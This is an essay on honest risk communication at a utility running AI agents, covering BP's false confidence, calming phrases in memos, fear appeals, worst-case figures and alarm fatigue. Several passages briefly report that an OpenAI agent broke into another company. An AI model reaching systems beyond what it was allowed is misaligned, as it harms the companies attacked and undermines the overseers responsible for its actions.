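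The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), chaired by former Secretary of State James Baker, found the same mistake at company level. BP had read falling injury rates as a sign that it was controlling the risk of explosions and fires, which gave it "a false sense of confidence". BP had told the panel not to look for the cause of the Texas City explosion, so the finding concerned how the company judged safety at all five of its US refineries. The U.S. Department of Energy (2007) highlighted the point about injury rates in its summary of the panel's findings. Even after the problem was recognized, one of the five refineries, in Toledo, Ohio, had a fatal release and fire, which CSB's *Investigation Digest* (2025) mentions in its review of Texas City 20 years on.

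The utility could repeat the mistake with a figure such as "operators accept 97 percent of the agents' recommendations". That figure measures acceptance on routine days, so it doesn't show what the agents would do in a storm or cyberattack, when a wrong action would matter most.

The Texas City case covers one company, and investigators write reports like these only after a disaster, so they rarely examine companies whose calm messages turned out to be right. Chernov and colleagues looked more widely, asking their 100 practitioners why bad news fails to reach the top. The table gives the five most common answers about each group.

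| Why managers avoid bad news | Share | Why employees hold it back | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing the problem is expensive and the owners have set strict targets | 58% | Fear of blame and punishment | 63% |
| Fear of looking incompetent over earlier decisions | 38% | Fear of losing income or promotion | 48% |
| Once told about a problem, they will have to solve it | 36% | The company's culture discourages it | 43% |
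| Employees should solve problems themselves | 28% | Fear of spoiling relations with colleagues or the boss | 32% |
| Fear of being held responsible, including in law | 27% | Fear of having to fix the problem themselves | 27% |

Of the 100 interviewees, 97 put most of the blame on managers for creating a climate in which nobody talks about problems. Their answer is more persuasive because they were themselves executives at various levels. The percentages are the share of people who mentioned each reason, so they don't measure how often that reason stops a warning. Part of the funding came from the foundation of a reinsurance company, which has an interest in preventing expensive accidents.

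Another reason, given by about 22 percent, is that employees don't fully understand the risks they are running. This matters more for AI than for refineries. A refinery worker can usually recognize a corroded pipe, but an operator may not know which of an agent's odd recommendations are worth reporting. The directors should therefore read a few randomly chosen original log entries each month alongside the summaries.

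### Firms that sell AI and firms that have bought it

Companies that sell AI have obvious reasons to play down its dangers to customers, investors and regulators. They also have reasons to play them up, because a dangerous product sounds powerful. A developer can do both, warning the public about AI in general while assuring a particular customer that the product in its control room is well tested. The utility should give more weight to what the supplier will put in the contract than to these statements.

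Firms that have bought AI get less attention, and their incentives to understate danger are clearer. The utility's managers promised savings from the agents, somebody's reputation depends on the choice, and a frank memo might draw attention from the insurers, the regulator and the union. The utility also knows less than the supplier, so it relies on the supplier's account of a fault, which can understate the problem too. Balog‐Way and colleagues add that the "deficit model" still has a large following in industry and government. A manager who believes in it will tend to treat a worried operator as someone who lacks the facts and needs calming.

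AI companies may expect worse in private than they admit. The Axios article *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported on 9 October that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers were privately planning for the political backlash after a catastrophic AI event. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, "or even power and water". Many industry insiders told Axios they expected a major event within six to 12 months, or by October 2027.

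These insiders are anonymous. Curi doesn't say how many there are or who employs them, and doesn't define "major event". Only OpenAI commented on the record. Its spokesperson confirmed that it runs such exercises but said the scenarios "are not treated as inevitable". Anthropic declined to comment. Companies and armies plan for many things they don't expect to happen. These companies also want to shape the laws that would follow a crisis, which gives their staff a motive to talk about one.

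The claim also looks high beside the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which put the chance of an AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2031 at no more than about one in four. Either the insiders are far more worried than the forecasters, or they mean something smaller, such as several days without online banking. The Axios report also doesn't prove that the companies are hiding their fears, since Anthropic's chief executive has publicly warned about a network of hijacked computers. The insiders' claim belongs on the utility's evidence sheet as a disputed claim from unnamed people at AI companies. It is also a good reason to ask the supplier what it would do for its customers on the day of such an attack, because power and water are on the insiders' list.

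### Checking a draft for calming phrases

Most of these pressures leave traces in the wording, so a writer can check for them before sending a message. The writer can mark every phrase that would make a reader feel safer, write down the evidence the organization has for each one, and ask whether the opposite claim would have needed more proof to be included.

The last step is the most useful because it exposes a double standard. If an engineer wanted to write "our agents are dangerous", the utility's managers would demand data and a second opinion. If nobody asked for either before someone wrote "our agents are safe", the sentence was included because people liked it.

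Here is a draft that the utility might send to all its staff:

> "You may have seen alarming stories about AI. We want to reassure you that our AI agents are completely safe. Our supplier has tested them rigorously and found no evidence of any threat to the network. We have had no serious incidents in a year of use, and our injury rate is the lowest ever. A person is always in control. There is no need for concern."

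| Calming phrase | Evidence the utility holds | Would the opposite have needed more proof? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| "completely safe" | None; nobody has estimated the chance that the agents cause a blackout | Yes, much more | Replace with what nobody has estimated yet |
| "tested them rigorously" | The supplier's word | Yes; a claim of sloppy testing would need the test results | Ask for the results, or leave it out |
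| "no evidence of any threat" | Tests that may not resemble the utility's network | Yes | Leave it out |
| "no serious incidents in a year" | The agents' log | No; the log would settle either claim | Keep, and add the errors that operators caught |
| "injury rate is the lowest ever" | Accident records | No, but it has nothing to do with the agents | Leave it out |
| "A person is always in control" | Nobody has checked the agents' permissions | Yes | Look up the permissions and list them |
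| "no need for concern" | None; it tells people how to feel | Yes | Replace with something staff can do |

Suppose the IT team looks up the permissions and finds that the agents can change pump speeds on their own. The claim that a person is always in control was then false, although its writer probably believed it. A corrected version might read:

> "Our control rooms use AI agents. They can change pump speeds without asking anyone, but an operator has to approve every valve change. They have caused no outages in a year of use. Operators rejected 3 of the last 100 valve changes the agents recommended. Nobody has yet estimated how likely the agents are to cause a regional blackout, or tested whether we could run the network by hand for several days. We will do both by the end of March and send you the results. If an agent gives you an instruction that looks wrong, don't follow it until you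 have called the control room."

This version is longer and less soothing, and a communications director might fairly object that it raises a problem without solving it. The date in March partly answers that objection, if the utility keeps to it.

The check examines phrases, so it misses omissions. BP's safety reports to its board could have passed it and still left out three major accidents. Someone who works with the agents every day should therefore read the draft and say what they know that it leaves out. Whoever bought the agents should not run the check. Keeping earlier drafts also helps, because a reader can compare the first with the last, see what disappeared, and ask who removed it.

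### When reassurance is warranted

Leaving exaggerated fears uncorrected also distorts the risk. If a clerk thinks "10 percent" is the chance of the utility's network failing, someone should explain that it isn't. A manager who has learned to distrust calming phrases may avoid them even when they are true, but exaggerated fear also does harm.

Reassurance is justified when someone has looked for the danger with a method that would probably have found it. In Goiânia, a clean screening result was good grounds for sending someone home, because a radiation detector would have picked up serious contamination. A lack of complaints is poor grounds for reassurance, because most people with a worry don't complain.

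Suppose a rumour goes round the utility that its agents could break into other companies, as OpenAI's did in July. The security team could test this by trying to reach the internet from every account that the agents use. If every attempt fails, the utility can write:

> "On 2 December we tried to reach the internet from all of our agents' accounts, and every attempt failed. This means the agents could not have used those accounts to break into another company the way OpenAI's agent did. The test doesn't rule out other faults, and we will repeat it whenever the supplier updates the agents."

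The message addresses the fear people actually have, gives them the evidence and the date, and states what the test didn't cover. Adding "Please don't worry" would tell them nothing more. The utility also commits to checking again, which matters because a supplier's update could make the claim false overnight.

Nobody can offer this kind of reassurance about human extinction or engineered pandemics, because no test at a water company would reveal either danger. If an operator asks whether AI could kill everyone, the shift supervisor can say that specialists disagree, give the range of their estimates, and explain what the utility is doing about the risks it can control. A supervisor who adds "but I'm sure it will be fine" should say that this is a personal hope.

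## Fear, vivid stories and exaggeration

An employer that avoids soothing language can still mislead its staff by frightening them. Suppose the utility's head of security thinks nobody will finish a careful page on catastrophic AI risk, and wants to open it with a story about a patient who dies when an AI-driven attack blacks out a hospital. Nothing like that has happened in the region, but readers would remember the story. Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied whether fear gets people to act. They have paid much less attention to whether frightened people end up with accurate beliefs, which matters more to an employer trying to inform its staff.

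### How people weigh a threat

A fear appeal is a message that stresses a serious and likely harm to get people to take a recommended action. The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992) to explain why some fear appeals work and others fail.

As Witte (1995) explains in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, people first weigh how bad a harm would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If it seems trivial or unlikely, they do nothing. This happened with radon in the United States, where officials urged most households to use a cheap test, but people assumed their own homes were fine.

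If the threat seems real, people weigh two kinds of efficacy. Response efficacy is the belief that the recommended action works, and self-efficacy is the belief that one can carry it out. A billing clerk who learns that attackers use AI to imitate managers' voices, and that calling back on a known number defeats the trick, will probably start calling back. Witte calls this danger control. Someone who sees a serious threat but no workable response turns to fear control, managing the feeling instead of the danger. That person may avoid the subject, deny the danger or decide that the messenger is being manipulative.

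In this model, the threat determines how strongly people respond, and efficacy determines whether they tackle the danger or their fear. Witte adds that a more alarming message makes people more willing to act only up to a critical point, where the threat begins to outweigh their confidence in the remedy and they give up. If Witte is right, adding a patient's death to the utility's page could make staff less careful unless the page also made them more confident about what to do.

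Witte suggests that hazards high on both of Slovic's scales, dread and unknown, combine high threat with low efficacy. AI catastrophe would be one of these hazards. Witte classes angry protest by people who live near a reactor as fear control, which is questionable because protest sometimes closes reactors. Similarly, an operator who reads the utility's page and complains to the union about the agents' permissions may be trying to control the danger.

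After Chernobyl in 1986, European governments tried to reassure people about their own reactors. Witte cites a poll near two French nuclear sites in which 11 percent of people wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40 percent wanted to know how the authorities would protect them if one happened. The utility's staff may likewise care more about how they would be protected than about how likely a catastrophe is.

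### Whether fear backfires

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples from 127 articles, with 27,372 people in all. People who saw a fear appeal ended up closer to the message's position than those who saw a milder message or none (*d* = 0.29). A randomly chosen person from the first group would be closer to it than one from the second about 58% of the time. The effect was 0.43 when the message included a statement about efficacy and 0.21 when it didn't.

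Tannenbaum and colleagues found no condition in which fear appeals backfired on average, though they sometimes did in single experiments. In one, a threat with low efficacy had an effect of −0.55, compared with 0.64 for the same threat with high efficacy, but each figure came from only 42 people. In the 21 samples that compared high with moderate fear, the stronger message did no better (*d* = −0.05). The head of security would therefore gain little by making a moderately worrying page terrifying.

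Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, came to a less favourable conclusion. They accepted only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour rather than intentions. In the six studies that qualified, threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (*d* = 0.31). One of the three argues on the blog Sciencer (2016) that earlier reviews disagreed because their criteria for including studies were too loose. Kok and colleagues reopened the dispute in 2018, and *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* lists seven published replies.

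*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022), a later review, addressed part of the disagreement by analysing 158 comparisons with 19,736 people. Fear appeals had an effect of 0.35 when they included a statement that the recommended action works, 0.23 when they cast doubt on the action, and 0.18 when they didn't mention whether it works. Telling people that they were capable of taking the action made no detectable difference, though only one experiment had varied that information by itself.

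The evidence suggests that fear appeals do not generally backfire, but the evidence on whether they change behaviour is weak. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* found 54 studies, only one of which measured behaviour. In that study, a fear appeal made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

Neither side has really tested the utility's hardest case. Fear appeals by definition recommend something, such as a vaccine or a condom, and the low-efficacy versions only cast doubt on it or leave out the assurance that it works. A meter reader who learns that AI might kill everyone has no similar way to protect themselves. In Bigsby and Albarracín's review, the closest category is messages about the environment and society, which had an effect of only 0.06. The figure in Tannenbaum and colleagues' review was 0.24, but that review also counted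 changes in attitude. On this evidence, the utility should expect a frightening page about extinction to do little, and should watch for possible denial.

### What experiments on AI messages measured

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a 2024 experiment, led by Tabi Ward, with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. Each person read one short story about facial recognition bias, deepfakes, a harmful chatbot or AI-designed chemical weapons. Half of the stories followed a single victim and half gave statistics about many. Every kind of story raised concern about AI, and the single-victim stories raised it slightly more, apparently because they were more vivid. (One caption in the write-up has the vividness result the wrong way round, but the text and the statistics agree with each other.)

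The most compelling story, about a victim of an AI-designed nerve agent, was the only one that described a hypothetical future event. The others came from news reports. Vividness therefore seems a poor guide to how well established a danger is. The researchers take no position on whether more concern would be good.

The Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilize the public on AI, tested which messages would make people act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), 1,063 Americans compared 18 messages on six themes. In each of 15 questions, they saw four messages and picked the ones most and least likely to get them to do something such as sign a petition. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children, and messages about human extinction scored lowest. But this method only ranks messages against one another, so it doesn't show whether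 even the top message would move many people to act.

Some critics think talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines about either AI catastrophe, present harms or benefits, or read none. The catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently lower concern about present harms, which stayed higher than concern about catastrophe throughout. In one experiment, they may have led people to think present harms would matter less, but a larger experiment didn't replicate the result.

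This only partly answers the worry that a paragraph on extinction would crowd out the one on passwords, because Hoes and Gilardi measured people's opinions right after they read a few headlines, not what they remembered a week later.

None of these experiments tested accuracy. Suppose the evidence supports a 5 percent chance of some disaster, but one employee believes the chance is 1 percent and another believes it is 60. A story that adds four percentage points to both beliefs makes the first employee exactly right and moves the second further from the truth. A researcher who measured average concern would count both changes as equal successes. People do hold beliefs like the second employee's. In the Politico poll, 17 percent of respondents thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity.

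Vivid messages can also mislead people about the facts. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes a study by Nyhan and colleagues in which pictures of sick children, meant to encourage vaccination, strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism. Stronger feelings also don't always lead to action. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave 1,654 American parents either a factual report on climate change or an AI-generated letter from the future, in some cases written as if by their own child. The letters increased empathy for future generations but had no detectable effect on support for climate policies or on donations. Bartsch, Bürgel and Frey (2026) showed homeowners videos about storms and hail. Testimonials from victims raised empathy, which predicted stronger intentions among the homeowners to protect their own homes. Empathy may be more likely to lead to action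 when people can take a concrete precaution that protects them directly.

### Choosing the frame that mobilizes

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that campaigners should start with the subjects people feel strongly about. Politicians respond to problems that voters rank highly, and AI ranks low. Anger about jobs, or about chatbots that harm children, could lead to safety testing, independent audits and legal liability, which would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They recommend vivid stories of real harms "regardless of how common they may be", because people judge how common an event is by how easily they can recall an example.

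For a campaign, much of this is reasonable. Its audience can ignore it, opponents will answer it, and everyone knows the campaigners want something. The argument still has gaps. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that the pressure might produce only shallow fixes, such as age limits on chatbots. In their focus groups, people who worried about their jobs tended to think retraining was up to them, and rarely connected the problem with politics. They attribute the low score for extinction partly to people avoiding reminders of death, but admit they haven't tested this for AI. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested several of the same theory's predictions about messages that mention death and found no support for them.

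An employer is in a different position because its staff rely on it for facts about their own workplace. If the utility picked stories for their effect, it would be exploiting its employees' tendency to misjudge how common such events are. Opening with stories about job losses would be particularly bad, because clerks would take them as news about the billing department.

The utility can still use stories. The story of the operator on the phone who nearly approved the wrong valve is true and vivid, and it also gives an accurate picture if the writer includes the number of rejected recommendations.

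The page should leave out the invented hospital patient. If the head of security wants to show how an attack could hurt people, the page can describe what the hospital's generators would run and for how long, and clearly label this a planning scenario.

### The swine flu worst case

In July 2009, a few months after a new strain of influenza appeared, the British government published planning figures for hospitals. The worst case, 65,000 deaths, was based on 30 percent of the population falling ill and 0.35 percent of those people dying. The lowest figure, 3,100 deaths, was based on 5 percent falling ill and 0.1 percent of those dying. Newspapers put the 65,000 figure in their headlines.

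| Figure for UK deaths | Published | Multiple of the final count |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case, 65,000 | July 2009 | 142 |
| Lowest case, 3,100 | July 2009 | 7 |
| Revised worst case, 19,000 | September 2009 | 42 |
| Revised worst case, 1,000 | October 2009 | 2 |
| Deaths counted, 457 | March 2010 | 1 |

In June 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe criticized officials for wasting public money and causing unjustified fear. Its resolution was based on a report by the British politician Paul Flynn.

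Dame Deirdre Hine's independent review for the UK's governments came out the following month and was much less critical. It found the response proportionate and effective overall, but also found that ministers and officials had expected too much from mathematical modelling in the early weeks, when modellers had very little data. In 2011 a House of Commons committee blamed the worst-case figures for sensational reporting and asked the government to also explain the most probable outcome to the public.

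The final count was far below even the lowest case, so the whole range was too high, probably because early in an outbreak doctors see severe cases and miss mild ones. By the end of 2009, officials estimated that about 26 in every 100,000 people who fell ill had died, roughly a thirteenth of the rate used to calculate the 65,000 figure. An outcome far below the worst case wouldn't by itself prove exaggeration, because a worst case is supposed to be unlikely, and vaccines and antiviral drugs may have saved some lives.

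### Stating a worst case beside a likely one

The obvious lesson from swine flu is to publish the most likely outcome next to the worst, which works for an epidemic that has already begun. For a disaster that may never happen, the most likely outcome is usually that nothing happens, and this is true even if the disaster has a 40 percent chance. If the utility gave its staff only "most likely, no blackout" and "worst case, a million customers cut off", they would be left to choose between calm and dread. It should also give them a bad but less extreme outcome.

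Each outcome needs a probability, or a statement that nobody has estimated one. Readers should see the assumptions behind the worst case, as anyone could have done with the 30 percent and the 0.35 percent in 2009. They also need to know what the figure is for, since a hospital that is ordering beds and a parent who is reading a headline will use 65,000 very differently. And the writer should commit to a date for revising the figures and send the revision to everyone who saw the original. For the utility, the result might be:

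> "Usually, a wrong recommendation from an agent leads only to a phone call. If an operator missed one, several thousand homes could lose water for a few hours. The worst case we plan for is a million customers without power for three days. That would take an agent's error, a major storm and a failed attempt to run the network by hand, all at once. Nobody has estimated how likely this is. We use it to decide how many crews and generators we need, not as a forecast. We will update this by the end of March."

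Listing the conditions also helps readers judge how likely a vivid story is, because extra detail makes a story more convincing but less likely. If the three conditions each had a one in ten chance and were independent, the chance of all three would be one in a thousand. They are probably not independent, because a storm also tires the operators, so the true chance would be higher. Readers can't take this into account if they get only the story of the dark hospital.

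### Whether AI firms' warnings are marketing

Some employees will dismiss the subject as advertising. Dunham (2026), in *What AI 'doom trolling' means for workforce planning*, reports the complaint that the heads of AI companies predict upheaval while selling the product that would cause it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of white-collar jobs, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made similar warnings about entry-level work. Both have since softened their claims.

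These warnings were about jobs, but critics make the same charge about warnings of extinction. They say such talk makes the product sound powerful and may also draw regulators' attention away from what AI does now. Hoes and Gilardi cite this criticism, though their experiments found no sign that such talk distracts the public from AI's current effects. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* called it fearmongering. *Big bang, low bar* replies that an extreme enough outcome deserves serious assessment even if it is unlikely.

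The strongest evidence against the marketing theory is that some warnings harm the people or companies that issue them. Jacob Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic to issue one, and OpenAI's admission that its agent had broken into another company was bad publicity. People with no AI product to sell are also worried. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters think a deadly or very costly AI-driven event by 2050 is more likely than not.

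Insiders tend to give higher figures for the worst outcomes. Evan Hubinger's estimate of the chance of human extinction within a decade is far higher than the median expert's estimate, even assuming rapid progress, of the chance of a much smaller catastrophe by 2030. The gap could come from inside knowledge, from the kind of people who join AI companies or from a wish to seem important, and outsiders can't tell which. A sincere warning can also help a company's business.

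A company's motive is a reason to look for other evidence, but it doesn't settle whether the warning is true. The utility should quote independent sources where they exist and tell employees when only a developer has the facts. It should be most careful when its own supplier warns of AI-driven attacks and, in the same meeting, offers a tool to stop them.

### Staff who can do little about the danger

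Witte's model gives the utility a reason to offer every reader some action, but it mustn't invent one. A clerk who believes that refusing to use chatbots will prevent extinction is as misinformed as one who believes the danger is zero. Many people already feel as helpless as the Minnesota truck driver who saw nothing to do about AI. A truthful message can describe what other people are doing, since the Delphi panel thought that practical precautions would lower the risk considerably. It might read:

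> "You can't prevent most of these dangers from your job, and we aren't asking you to. Governments and AI developers can reduce them, and specialists expect practical safeguards to help. You can influence that as a voter. At work, please protect your passwords and report any instruction that looks wrong. We are preparing to run the network by hand if the agents fail."

Employees may be frightened even if they seem calm after the briefing. *Appeal to fear in health care* describes research from 1953 in which Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach identified three defensive reactions to alarming messages: not paying attention, attacking the person who delivers them, and avoiding or playing down the subject. An employee who jokes, goes quiet or gets irritated may therefore be badly frightened, though an angry question may simply be a good question.

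The consulting firm Mercer found that 62 percent of employees think leaders underestimate AI's emotional impact, according to Dunham. Worry about a real danger isn't an illness, and most worried people will need only an honest conversation. Supervisors should look for lasting changes, such as when a colleague stops sleeping, reads about AI through every shift or no longer sees any point in making plans. They should ask about it in private, listen without arguing about probabilities, and offer the company's counselling or occupational health service. If anyone talks of suicide, the supervisor should stay with that person and get emergency help at once, whatever the cause.

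A control room operator who is too anxious to concentrate may miss a valve error. An operator in that state should be able to ask for a break or a different shift without hurting their chances of promotion. The utility shouldn't send out its page on catastrophic risk an hour before the night shift begins.

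## Warning fatigue: how often to warn, and about what

An employer that can describe a danger accurately still has to decide how often to warn staff about it. Suppose the utility's security team receives a notice about some AI threat nearly every week, from the supplier, a government agency or the news. Staff may stop reading the notices if the team forwards all of them, but if it forwards none, control room staff could learn about a serious threat from television.

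"Warning fatigue" is a loose name for several problems that need different remedies. Alarm fatigue occurs when people respond more slowly or weakly to signals because there are too many, most of which need no action. An operator with alarm fatigue may trust the system completely and still not notice its next beep. The false-alarm effect occurs when people lose trust in a warning source because the events it warned about didn't happen, and it can begin with a single warning. Message fatigue is weariness with a message that people have heard many times, even when they believe it. Rewriting the yearly password reminder might relieve message fatigue, but it wouldn't help an operator whose screen beeps 200 times a shift.

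### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

Intensive care units have the best records of alarm overload because their bedside monitors can store every alarm. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) collected about 2.56 million alarms from 461 patients at a San Francisco hospital over one month. Most appeared only as text, but 381,560 made a sound, an average of 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. Nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms that signaled abnormal heart rhythms, which a patient can set off by brushing their teeth, and found that 88.8 percent were false.

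An alarm can also be correct and need no action. Of the 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, 93 percent were for episodes too short to treat. *Evaluation of the sensory environment in a large tertiary ICU* describes another unit, where monitors sounded or flashed about once every 88 seconds per bed and staff acted on 5 percent of the alarms. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* cites an older one-week count from a children's unit, where 5.5 percent of 2,176 alarms led to a change in treatment.

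Nurses in these units come to hear alarms as background noise, and some silence them without checking the patient or switch them off for good. In 2010 a patient at an American hospital died after several low-heart-rate alarms that nobody on the unit remembered hearing. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed. The evidence linking alarm counts to deaths comes largely from investigations like this one, because the counts don't measure how staff responses weaken. Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) also found in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* that researchers have no agreed definition of the term, so studies of it may measure different things.

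Hospitals have had limited success in reducing the number of alarms. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* reports a pilot project in which one unit changed its monitors' default settings and gave staff standard training, but this did not solve the problem. Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão (2026), in *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, associate programmes that combine several measures with fewer alarms that need no action. Ong, Vidanes and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units*, are more doubtful. They reviewed 13 publications and found no proof that combined programmes work better than single measures, and little direct evidence that patients were safer. A German programme made its units slightly quieter, but part of the improvement was lost by the later follow-up.

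The utility's control rooms will therefore find it easier to limit alarms when they install an AI agent than to remove them later. Drew and colleagues suggest that monitors report one common heart condition only when it starts and stops. An agent that detects a faulty sensor could likewise alert the operators once, and again when the sensor recovers, instead of every few minutes.

### The false-alarm effect and tornadoes

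To study the false-alarm effect, the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz told volunteers to expect an electric shock, cancelled it, and later warned them again (*Cry Wolf*, 1984). Bodily signs of fear, such as a faster heartbeat, were generally weaker the second time. But the volunteers could only sit and wait, and the person warning them also controlled the shock. Weather forecasters don't control the weather, so people may forgive their false alarms more easily.

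Tornado warnings are a better test because people have to act on them, and about three in four American warnings are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in places with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings that no tornado followed). They estimated that tornadoes killed 12 to 29 percent more people and injured 14 to 32 percent more where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between places. They had no data on how people responded to the warnings, so they inferred that people had ignored them.

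Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 residents within weeks of 17 tornadoes or warnings between 2008 and 2010 for *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*. They compared residents' responses with their county's false alarm ratio, the share of tornado warnings that proved false. In their model, a ratio ten percentage points higher was associated with about 18 percent lower odds of taking any protective action, and about 39 percent lower odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing. Yet residents didn't seem to know the ratio. Nearly two-thirds rated false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although the true ratio was above half in most places, and their beliefs about it didn't predict what they did. They may react to false alarms without being able to put a number on them, or counties with higher ratios may differ in some other way that explains the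 result. Only 11 percent of the households the team tried to reach took part.

In a regional survey, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, found that people who thought the National Weather Service's warnings were inaccurate trusted the service less, and that people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would act on a hypothetical warning. Both false alarms and missed tornadoes counted against the service. By contrast, Lim, Liu and Egnoto, in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States in 2016 and found that a county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had acted.

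These results are mixed partly because the researchers measured different outcomes, including deaths, recent behaviour and imagined behaviour. Some used the official record of false alarms, while others used what people believed about it. About 30 percent of the people in Lim and colleagues' surveys also lived in counties where no tornado had followed any warning in five years, which left less variation in false-alarm rates for detecting an effect. The evidence supports a real but modest effect, though a high rate of false alarms doesn't always produce it. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) reviews research finding that most people who flee a hurricane unnecessarily will leave again the next time.

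### Why most alerts about rare events are false

Even an excellent detector produces mostly false alarms when the event is rare. Suppose 1 day in 1,000 holds a real incident at the utility, and a detector is right 99 percent of the time on both incident days and quiet days. In 100,000 days there would be 100 incidents, and the detector would catch 99. It would also give a false alert on 1 percent of the 99,900 quiet days, which is 999 alerts. The share of alerts that are real is

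99 / (99 + 999) = 9 percent.

The utility would get about four alerts a year but have a real incident only about once every three years. If incidents were ten times rarer, only about 1 percent of the alerts would be real. *Detecting Bioterror Attacks by Screening Blood Donors* describes a more extreme case. Screening American blood donations for signs of a biological attack, with a test that clears 99 percent of healthy donors, would produce 139,000 false alarms a year and perhaps four true ones.

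If a manager tells staff that the detector is "99 percent accurate," they will expect nearly every alert to be real and may feel deceived after the third false alarm. A better description of the same detector is that about one in eleven of its alerts turns out to be real.

That honesty has a drawback, because people tend to respond to alarms in proportion to how often they think the alarms are right, as Lim and colleagues note from earlier experiments. If operators responded to a random 9 percent of the alerts, they would miss about ten of every eleven real incidents the detector caught. The utility can reduce this problem by having the security team check each alert before anyone else receives it. If the check were right nine times in ten, and its mistakes were independent of the detector's, it would pass on 89 of the 99 real alerts and 100 of the 999 false ones. Nearly half of the alerts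 that staff received would be real. The check would also stop ten real alerts and delay the rest, so it suits a slow threat better than an agent that is already changing pump speeds.

### Moving the threshold

Most detectors produce a score or probability, and somebody decides how high it must be to trigger an alert. Designers of safety systems usually set this threshold low because a missed accident is worse than a false alarm (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019, *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*).

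LeClerc tested the choice with 354 students who played managers of a road crew. On each of 60 nights, they could salt the roads for $1,000 or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell below freezing, which it did on 18 nights. A computer advised them, and LeClerc varied how likely a freeze had to be before the computer advised salting. The table gives the result for someone who always followed the advice.

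| Chance of freezing needed for an alert | Alerts | False alarms | Freezes missed | Share of alerts that were false | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | 68% | $56,000 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | 64% | $55,000 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | 60% | $60,000 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | 53% | $70,000 |

Raising the threshold from 10 to 40 percent cut false alarms from 38 to 8 but missed 11 of the 18 freezes. The remaining alerts were hardly more reliable, since more than half were still false. The cheapest threshold was 20 percent, because the precaution cost $1,000 and prevented a $5,000 loss. In general, a precaution is worth taking when the chance of harm is greater than the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it prevents.

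Under this rule, a 9 percent alert can be worth acting on. If disconnecting the utility's agents for a day costs $50,000 and would prevent a $5 million outage, it is worth doing whenever the chance of that outage is above 1 percent. *From El Niño forecasts to proportionate public health action* applies the same reasoning to epidemics: officials can accept many false alarms when the response is to update a clinical alert, but need more confidence before they reorganize health services.

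The calculation assumes that people keep following the advice. In LeClerc's experiment they often didn't, and when they received advice alone, their trust in the forecasts stayed below 3 on a six-point scale at all four thresholds. The published account, *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), concludes that very high and very low false-alarm rates led to worse decisions, while a slightly lower rate made no significant difference. People made better decisions and followed the advice more often when they were also told the chance of freezing.

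Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, found something similar with 240 students who each made 100 choices between a certain cost and a risky loss. False alarms weakened flat advice to abandon their usual choice more than they weakened a stated probability, because the advice sounded certain. Giving both kept most of the benefits of each. Stating probabilities doesn't remove the effect, though. In an experiment described in *Weathering Climate Change*, farmers made worse decisions after false alarms from probabilistic forecasts, and were willing to pay less for a real forecasting service.

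Around 2012 American forecasters began to issue fewer tornado warnings. Lim and colleagues report that false alarms fell, but so did the share of tornadoes forecasters caught and the notice they gave. An expert quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* said that forecasters' skill hadn't changed and that they had adopted "a higher threshold for warning". Volcano researchers favour warning more readily. Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026), in *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, estimated that a forecasting model could have cut the losses from the 2014 eruption of Mount Ontake in Japan, which killed 63 people, by about 90 percent, despite 40 false alarms. A false alarm there means closing some hiking trails. The estimate is retrospective and assumes that officials and hikers would have kept obeying warnings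 after dozens of false alarms.

### Message fatigue and the pandemic

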